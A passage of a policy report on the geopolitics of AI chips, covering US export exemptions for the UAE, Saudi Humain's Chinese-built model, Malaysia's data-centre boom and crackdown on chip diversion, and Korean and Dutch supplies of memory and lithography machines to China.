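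Eight months later the administration stopped requiring licences from the main Emirati buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 10 July 2026.

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence, but state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
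| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence, and no expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI | Licence required, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Licence required, unless BIS approves the company |

The rule also put the UAE in a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, that can receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licences. The UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control regimes (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

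To keep G42's exemption after 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either apply to BIS for approval or "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. AGBI described G42's plans to raise outside capital as still at an early stage.

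### Humain

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain's announced plans are similar in scale to G42's. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* lists about 600,000 Nvidia chips, a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts with xAI as its first customer, and enough AMD chips to draw up to a gigawatt by 2030. By September 2026 Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion a gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 megawatts before any borrowing.

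The November 2025 approval covered about 6 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips. The July 2026 rule left out Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs a licence for the rest.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5-gigawatt campus, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | More than 6 gigawatts |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain in November 2025 |
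| Under construction or running | First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE due by the end of 2026 | Construction on schedule in September 2026, according to Humain |

On 17 November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as "supposed to be live this year". American cloud companies already run smaller data centres in the Gulf, but most of the gigawatts reported in headlines are only planned. Estimates of how much computing power the Gulf has added to the world's total should therefore start from the much smaller figures for chips licensed and installed.

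### American chips running Chinese models

Both countries rely on American chips but also use Chinese models. The UAE's K2 Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia's Humain went further and commissioned an Arabic model, humain-m3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax. HUMAIN (2026) announced the model on 3 September 2026. *沙特Humain借力中国MiniMax，推出阿拉伯语AI模型*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, called it a national AI platform.

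The model has 428 billion parameters and is built on MiniMax-M3, which MiniMax released as an open model in June 2026. Further training on more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of Arabic material adapted it to the language. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports these figures. It quotes Chinese analyst Chen Jing, who sees a change in what Chinese companies sell abroad. They used to sell finished chatbots and office assistants, but MiniMax has now supplied the foundation for another country's own model.

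The K2 Think team downloaded Qwen, but Humain commissioned a model from MiniMax, which creates a closer tie because Humain may need MiniMax again for the next version. Humain also spent money and risked annoying Washington, so its choice counts as hedging.

Gulf companies can run Chinese models on American chips because American export controls apply to hardware. Exporters need a licence to send an advanced chip to Riyadh, but nobody needs one to run MiniMax-M3 on it. American companies have begun to compete with China in open models. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Peng Xiao as calling frontier open models "essential". If the alliance produces good American open models, Gulf companies could switch to them from Chinese models and still have their own copies.

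Chinese models give the Gulf states some protection against losing American models, but not against losing American chips, which give the United States its greatest power over them. If an American developer cut off access to its models, which are easier to replace than chips, Humain could carry on with humain-m3. If Washington stopped exporting chips, Humain could keep running the ones it had but could not easily buy more, because Huawei has had few to export and American guidance makes using them risky.

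### What the security conditions cover

Most of the published conditions on chip exports to the Gulf are meant to keep China from obtaining or using the chips. In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to prevent diversion and to work with the United States on checking who uses the computing power. The November 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the Commerce Department did not say what these were. *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions either. The Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, asked the department to publish the conditions so that companies would know what to build. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, G42 built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications.

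Until the July 2026 exemption, G42 needed licences and officials could argue over each one. Some of them worried that G42 would serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate. Exporters must still check every end user, and an exemption does not override other restrictions on particular uses and users (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also applies in the UAE, so an Emirati operator can serve small Chinese customers but needs permission to serve one that wants to train a large model.

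None of the published terms covers the safety of the models. The July rule does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before running it on exempt chips, or to report an AI incident, and it does not restrict Chinese models. The private assurances and licence conditions may go further. But the United States had more leverage over G42 and Humain than it has over most foreign AI companies, and in public it used that leverage to protect hardware. Making safety testing a condition of chip access would have been a direct way to spread a safety norm to a hedging state.

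### Gulf money in American laboratories

Gulf investors also help fund the American companies that build frontier models. In March 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The same month Mubadala and G42 launched MGX. Within days MGX was in early talks to invest in OpenAI's plans to make chips, according to IANS's *Abu Dhabi-backed investment firm in talks to back OpenAI’s chip venture*.

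| Date | Gulf investor | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Company linked to Mubadala | About $500 million of Anthropic shares |
| October 2024 | MGX | Part of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round |
| December 2024 | MGX and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding | Part of xAI's $6 billion round |
| February 2026 | MGX | Part of Anthropic's $30 billion round |
| February 2026 | Humain | $3 billion in xAI |

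Some amounts in the table are for whole funding rounds. Gulf investors contributed only part of each, and the companies did not announce how much. The UAE has pledged far more to the United States, $1.4 trillion according to The Next Web, but that pledge covers many industries besides AI.

Some of this money is tied to chips. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reports that in exchange for the July 2026 exemption, the UAE committed to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. Building a data centre in Abu Dhabi may thus lead the UAE to help fund another in America. Laboratories with such backing can also buy computing power sooner than their revenue would allow. This affects the race whether or not the Abu Dhabi campus is ever finished.

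### What the Iran war changed

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. Reuters confirmed from two sources that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

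Emirati officials then started to redesign the campus, six people told Reuters in September. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country to replace the single site. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Stargate UAE's first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and the target for the first 200 megawatts stayed at 2026. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timing of the remaining 4 gigawatts.

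The war with Iran made the data centres more dangerous to build, but it also improved the UAE's access to chips. In the July rule, BIS justified the UAE's better treatment partly by the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly once the operation began.

Critics doubted that help in a war justified relaxing chip controls. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

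### Lock-in, or a reward for having a Chinese option

Supporters of the deals argue that the agreements tie the Gulf to American technology. The Middle East Institute expects data centres there to stay "anchored" to American suppliers as they grow, and wants the same model for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia, so that those countries choose American technology over Chinese. It also presents the deals as part of a "compute marathon" in which the United States must build more capacity than China, an argument that treats winning over a hedging state as a way to move faster in the race.

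The analyst Gökhan Ereli is less enthusiastic about such arrangements but agrees that they bind the states that accept them. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) observes that the United States bundled chips for the Gulf with investment commitments and political alignment. A state that accepts such terms relieves its immediate chip shortage but becomes more dependent on the United States. G42's record fits this well. The company removed Huawei's equipment, accepted American monitoring and may now have to sell a controlling stake, yet its exemption still has an expiry date.

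The opposing view is that the Gulf got these terms because it could have turned to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Beijing needs to court third countries to build its coalition, which gives power to "swing countries" between the two sides. G42 could offer to remove Huawei equipment only because it had bought some, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months after G42 promised to remove it. Other governments might conclude that they should sign a few Chinese contracts so that they can later cancel them in return for better terms.

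That account works best for 2024. By July 2026, when the UAE won the exemption, its largest concession, G42 had held no Chinese shares for more than two years and had much less left to give up. In November 2025 G42 and Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, had received equal approvals on the same day. Eight months later only the UAE got the exemption, and BIS cited the war, trade and Emirati investment in the United States. If Washington had been using concessions mainly to keep states from turning to China, it would have had reason to include Saudi Arabia, since Humain was free enough to launch a Chinese-built model two months later.

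The official reasons may be incomplete, however. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* alleges that investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration, and counts at least ten policy actions since then that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the White House denies any conflict of interest. But if the investment did influence policy, other middle powers can learn less from the Emirati case about the value of a Chinese option, because few of them could make a similar investment.

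Most plausibly, the option of turning to China helped the UAE get American chips, and American leverage grew once it had them. Each new hall of Nvidia chips gives the UAE more to lose if exports stop, and no Chinese supplier could replace them soon. The United States has less control over which models the two countries use, as Humain's agreement with MiniMax shows. Even if G42 becomes an American company by April 2027, the Emirati government could still run Chinese models on the chips that its own agencies may now buy without a licence.

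## Malaysia as a host for both American and Chinese computing

The UAE's G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring to get Nvidia chips. Malaysian data-centre owners had to do neither. Until November 2026, exporters needed no licence to send advanced American chips to Malaysia, and the owners could rent out computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

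### The boom in Johor

Most of Malaysia's data centre industry is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore, short of land and power, paused new data centres in 2019 for about three years, and developers built in Johor instead. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic research office AMRO, finds that Johor had almost no capacity in 2020 but about 80 percent of Malaysia's total in 2024.

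Data centres' share of the investment Malaysia approved rose from 0.4 percent in 2021 to 43.9 percent in the first half of 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By the end of September, the year's total for data centres, including cloud computing, had reached RM123.5 billion, or about US$30 billion (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

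Estimates of how much computing this money will buy vary widely. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports that the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 megawatts operating in Johor in the first half of 2026, 602 under construction and 2,486 planned. Knight Frank, another consultancy, put the pipeline at 8,542 megawatts, nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's total for capacity under construction or planned, probably because it includes projects at an earlier stage. Demand for existing capacity is clearly strong, as Knight Frank puts the vacancy rate at 0.7 percent in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

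The research group Epoch AI estimates that DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, has 473 megawatts at its main Johor site. That is enough for the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have let all of Malaysia import 50,000 H100s over three years.

The investors and tenants come from both the United States and China. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists TikTok, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies that have invested in Johor. Across all industries, American companies were Malaysia's largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by Chinese and Singaporean companies with around RM38 billion each.

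### Neutrality and the Huawei announcement

Malaysia describes its policy as neutrality. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that a former trade minister said this includes getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. In practice, Malaysia has bought from Nvidia, and its best-known attempt to add Huawei lasted about a day.

On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run Huawei's Ascend chips at national scale. A local company, Skyvast, would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, alongside a DeepSeek model. BIS had issued its warning about Ascend chips six days earlier. On 20 May Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting the remarks about Huawei, without giving a reason. The trade ministry then described the project as a private venture that the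 government had neither developed nor endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Fear of American penalties is the obvious explanation, but a junior minister may simply have presented a company's plan as national policy. The sceptics Haacke and Ciorciari describe, who suspect that some apparent hedging is only disagreement between ministries, could cite this case.

The abandoned plan was also small. Even if each of its few thousand units was a server with eight Chinese chips, the total would have been less than 5 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to DayOne's campus. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that the full Chinese stack had arrived and that the administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule just in time. The plan became an argument in Washington for exporting American chips faster.

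### Chips that leave Malaysia

China can gain computing power through Malaysia in two ways. Smugglers can send controlled chips on to China, or Chinese companies can use chips that stay in Malaysia.

The most cited estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from a June 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Using press investigations and other public evidence, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide what they do, so little of the trade is visible.

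The Financial Times took a narrower approach in July 2025. From sales contracts, company filings and interviews, it concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Chinese sellers were then asking about $60,000 per chip for Nvidia's B200 in complete racks, which gives:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $60,000 ≈ 17,000 chips

At that rate, about 67,000 chips would arrive in a year, which is below CNAS's median estimate but well within its range. Nvidia disputed this account, arguing that data centres built from smuggled chips make no technical or economic sense because the company does not support them. Both estimates cover every route into China and do not separate out Malaysia's share.

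The best-documented case involving Malaysia began in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would end up with a set of servers. Singapore's home affairs minister said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers, which might contain Nvidia chips, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. Investigators did not yet know whether they had stayed there. The case involves about $390 million of equipment. The charges are based on the alleged lies to suppliers, and Singapore says it has no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls.

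Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. The police said in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. American officials have complained for years about lax enforcement in Southeast Asia, but in this case the Singapore police were asking them for more help.

### Chips that stay in Malaysia

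Chinese companies rented computing power in Malaysia openly, and American law before November 2026 was usually read as allowing it. In one case, reported by the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it home.

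Larger customers use intermediaries. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Malaysian law does not require operators to disclose who uses their computers. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits their Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer.

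People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that half, 700 megawatts, must run ordinary services such as social media and online shopping. But suppose that a quarter of it, 175 megawatts, holds AI chips as densely as DayOne's campus, which has the equivalent of about 1,235 H100s per megawatt:

175 × 1,235 ≈ 216,000 H100 equivalents

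The result is larger than CNAS's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024. The figure of a quarter is only an assumption, and the number of chips rented at one time is not directly comparable with the number smuggled in a year. But Chinese companies may well have obtained more computing power by renting chips in Malaysia than from chips smuggled through the country.

Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that smuggling has eroded the American lead in AI. Rented chips can erode it too, since a model trained in Johor is no weaker than one trained in Hangzhou, but Washington keeps more control over them. It can do little about a chip already in China, whereas an operator in Johor has to care about American rules because it wants to buy the next generation of chips.

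### Permits, then a crackdown

Malaysia's first response dealt only with smuggling. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit for any advanced American AI chip leaving or passing through the country, with 30 days' notice to the authorities. Companies still needed no licence to import chips, and the rule did not restrict how they used chips within Malaysia.

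That was enough until November 2026, when the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive drew attention to Megaspeed. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had seen no "credible evidence". On 12 November he said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 13 November the ministry stressed that it had not cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips.

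BIS issued its rule on remote access that month. Speaking in Shenzhen afterwards, Johari asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what services operators could still offer third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). But he also told Malaysian operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

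Under the rule, an operator that starts using chips already in Malaysia for a large Chinese customer needs a licence, even if it imported them for another purpose. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rentals, so operators who thought their Chinese contracts were lawful may have to defend them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims "contestable".

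On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, three of them listed under Malaysia. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. Malaysia told data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

Lenders had reacted before the rule came out. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of financing deals for new data centres had stalled, and YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value in a week. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. That may be too pessimistic, because some operators had reserved electricity to lock in its price, not because they had customers. American cloud companies, which the rule exempts, are in a better position.

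### A trade agreement that never took effect

Malaysia's cooperation in November closely followed a trade agreement that its government considers dead. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed the agreement on 26 October 2025, and it set a 19 percent American tariff on most Malaysian goods. In return, Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" (The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025). The United States could end the deal and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia signed a new trade agreement with a country that jeopardised essential American interests.

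Those terms are hard to reconcile with neutrality, and many Malaysians said so. The first question in the trade ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (MITI, 2025) is whether the agreement would force Malaysia to follow American sanctions.

Malaysia never ratified the agreement. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, and in March Johari called the agreement "null and void", as Stock recounts in *Malaysia and the United States*. But neither government had sent a formal notice of termination, so RANE judged the agreement's legal status unclear in *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026).

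Johari has since appealed to it anyway. Washington now charges a 10 percent tariff over forced labour and has proposed another of 18 to 25 percent over excess manufacturing capacity. Malaysia is negotiating into early 2027 to keep the total at the agreed 19 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). The lower proposed rate would bring the total to 28 percent, as Johari acknowledged in The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). The text would not have protected Malaysia much, because it left both sides free to impose further tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security.

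| Term of the October 2025 agreement | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Malaysia aligns with American export controls and stops its companies from undermining them | Malaysia told operators to comply with the November 2026 rule |
| Malaysia cooperates in restricting dealings with companies on the American trade blacklist | Malaysia told operators not to serve Megaspeed and its six related companies |
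| The United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies export controls | The United States added Malaysia to the countries that need licences for advanced chips |

Malaysia thus did much of what the agreement required on export controls, without receiving the agreed tariff rate or easier access to chips. Control over chips gave the United States enough leverage to secure this cooperation without a treaty.

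### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia and Thailand face the same licence requirement but have built less. Indonesia, which has joined China's WAICO, offers land and power. A 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam, near Singapore, is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia chips in early 2027. DayOne is helping to develop it and Firmus, an Australian company, will operate it, so the campus qualifies for the exemption for American companies only if the end user is American. Thailand has a mature electronics industry with many Chinese manufacturers, and its data centres also attract American and Chinese companies. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and the Megaspeed blacklisting a year later included a company in Thailand. Neither country had joined Pax Silica by September 2026.

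### Hedging or exploiting gaps

Wong and colleagues argue that the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can still draw on both American and Chinese technology "to a surprising degree". Chinese models are cheap, and in June 2026 Washington showed that it could cut foreigners off from leading American ones. The region also has things to offer, since Malaysia alone does 13 percent of the world's outsourced chip packaging and testing. In Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution warns that if Washington presses these countries too hard to give up Chinese technology, they could turn away from American AI.

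Wong and colleagues distinguish hedging from exploiting gaps in export controls, and want ASEAN's hedging to become less opportunistic. By that standard, much of the Johor boom was exploitation rather than hedging. Renting American chips to Chinese companies brought Malaysia a great deal of money at very little cost, but it provided no second source of chips. When Washington closed the gap in its controls, Malaysian operators had no comparable supply of Huawei chips to turn to.

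Malaysia did spread its risk among customers. A data centre with American tenants can survive the loss of Chinese ones, and industry sources told Mustaffa that operators with an established and varied business were less exposed. This protects individual companies better than it protects the country's access to chips. The Huawei plan, which the government disowned almost at once, would have been closer to a hedge in hardware, since Malaysia would have accepted weaker chips and American displeasure to gain a second supplier.

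Hass's warning has not come true so far. Washington put heavy pressure on Malaysia in November 2026, and Malaysia complied, at least in public. ASEAN states can probably still hedge in models, which they can download, and in investment, where Chinese money remains welcome. They have little to hedge with in advanced chips until a Chinese supplier can export in volume.

While the gap lasted, the boom in Johor probably did more to shift computing power towards Chinese developers than to increase the world's total. Nvidia's best chips have been scarce, so many of those in Johor would otherwise have gone to buyers elsewhere. The boom also gave Washington a reason to extend its controls to five more countries.

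The law that Malaysia is considering could help with overseeing dangerous training runs as well as enforcing export controls. If operators had to report who was using large numbers of chips, the government could also find out who was training large models in Malaysia, which any such oversight would require. So far, Malaysian officials have discussed the law in connection with smuggling and American restrictions, not AI safety.

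## South Korea and the Netherlands as suppliers to both sides

Malaysia only hosts chips, so it had little to bargain with when Washington tightened its chip rules. South Korea and the Netherlands have more leverage. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors and the memory. Both countries are American allies that earn a great deal in China. As sellers, they hedge by giving up some Chinese sales to stay on good terms with Washington, while putting up with American pressure so they can keep the rest. It is hard to tell how much of this is governments guarding against national risks and how much is companies protecting their profits.

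### What the memory and the machines do

An AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap. Manufacturers stack eight or more memory chips on top of one another, connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires and mount the stack beside the processor. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read about 3,350 gigabytes from it per second. A typical language model has to read all its parameters to produce each token of text. If it has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, an H100 serving a single user can manage at most:

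3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

A processor with faster arithmetic but the same memory would perform no better. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. Micron gives the United States a domestic supplier, but it could not soon replace the other two.

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chipmakers repeat this for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use the shortest. ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, delivered just 48 of them in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

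Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, though this is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's AI chips this way, so the older machines matter to the AI race too.

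### Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND memory, which stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes ordinary working memory in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020 as part of a $9 billion deal. Neither company makes its HBM in China. The factories depend on American equipment, so when the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, the companies needed American permission to keep the factories running.

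| Period | Terms for bringing American equipment into the factories |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Temporary waiver |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | "Validated end-user" status: most equipment without a licence, and no time limit |
| 2026 | Annual licences with limits on quantity |
| 2027 | Still under negotiation in early November 2026 |

BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of the special status and complained that no American-owned factory had the same privilege. BIS said it would license what the companies needed to operate their existing factories, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. In the rule itself, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. The companies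 got their licences for 2026, which is why TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025) describes the outcome as a partial escape, but they now have to reapply every year.

SK Hynix tested the ban on expansion in 2026. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York state and wanted to help pay for them by producing more in Dalian. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company argued that it was only filling an empty cleanroom in an existing building (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, did not want more American tools used in China to add capacity.

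On 4 December 2026 Solidigm dropped the New York plan, having still not received the Dalian licences. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that a weaker NAND market contributed to the decision. Even so, Washington had not relaxed its limits on a factory in China when offered one of the largest chip investments in the United States.

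Uncertainty about licences may also be leading Samsung and SK Hynix to spend sooner. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Those plans appear to conflict with BIS's refusal to license upgrades, unless the companies can carry them out within their annual allowances or with tools from elsewhere.

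### Memory sales to China

Korean companies can sell ordinary memory to Chinese customers, but in December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold to China, including HBM made abroad with American technology. The rule covered Korean companies directly, so South Korea did not have to pass one of its own.

Chinese buyers anticipated the controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. In this case the United States caused the delay, since press reports of the planned restriction appeared about four months before BIS issued it.

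Korean HBM can still reach China legally inside American products. Nvidia's H200, which approved Chinese customers can now buy, carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, much of it from SK Hynix. The US government therefore decides how much of South Korea's most valuable memory goes to China, and in which form.

### Dutch limits on ASML since 2019

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports itself, though often at American urging. In 2018 it licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. It let that licence lapse in 2019 after American lobbying, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that the US government believed one might be operating there. ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

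The Dutch limits on older machines came later and in stages. The shares in the table up to 2025 cover machine sales but not servicing.

| Year | Change in Dutch controls | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None, but the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October | 14% |
| 2023 | Licences for newer immersion machines from September | 29% |
| 2024 | Licences for two older immersion models from September | 41% |
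| 2025 | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment from April | 33% |
| 2026 | None as of early December, but a US bill would ban all immersion machines | About 20% (ASML's forecast) |

China's share nearly tripled in the two years after the first American restrictions. Lapshin, writing for the investment site Oninvest, attributes the later fall to export restrictions and to demand returning to normal.

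The fall in China's share also overstates the fall in ASML's sales there, because ASML is selling much more to everyone else. Its revenue was €8.8 billion, €9.3 billion and €11.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be €41.5 billion, and China's 20 percent share will be €8.3 billion. Applying the 33 percent share to all of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion gives €10.8 billion, which is probably too high because China's share of servicing is smaller. ASML's Chinese revenue may fall by less than a quarter in 2026, while China's share falls by about two fifths.

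### American pressure over older machines and servicing

The bill in the last row of the table is the MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in Congress in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion machines to China and stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the machines because the machines depend on American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines and loss of access to that technology among the possible penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and its supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill.

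A servicing ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than a sales ban. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without it, the share of Chinese factories' chips that work would fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could also cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by slightly more.

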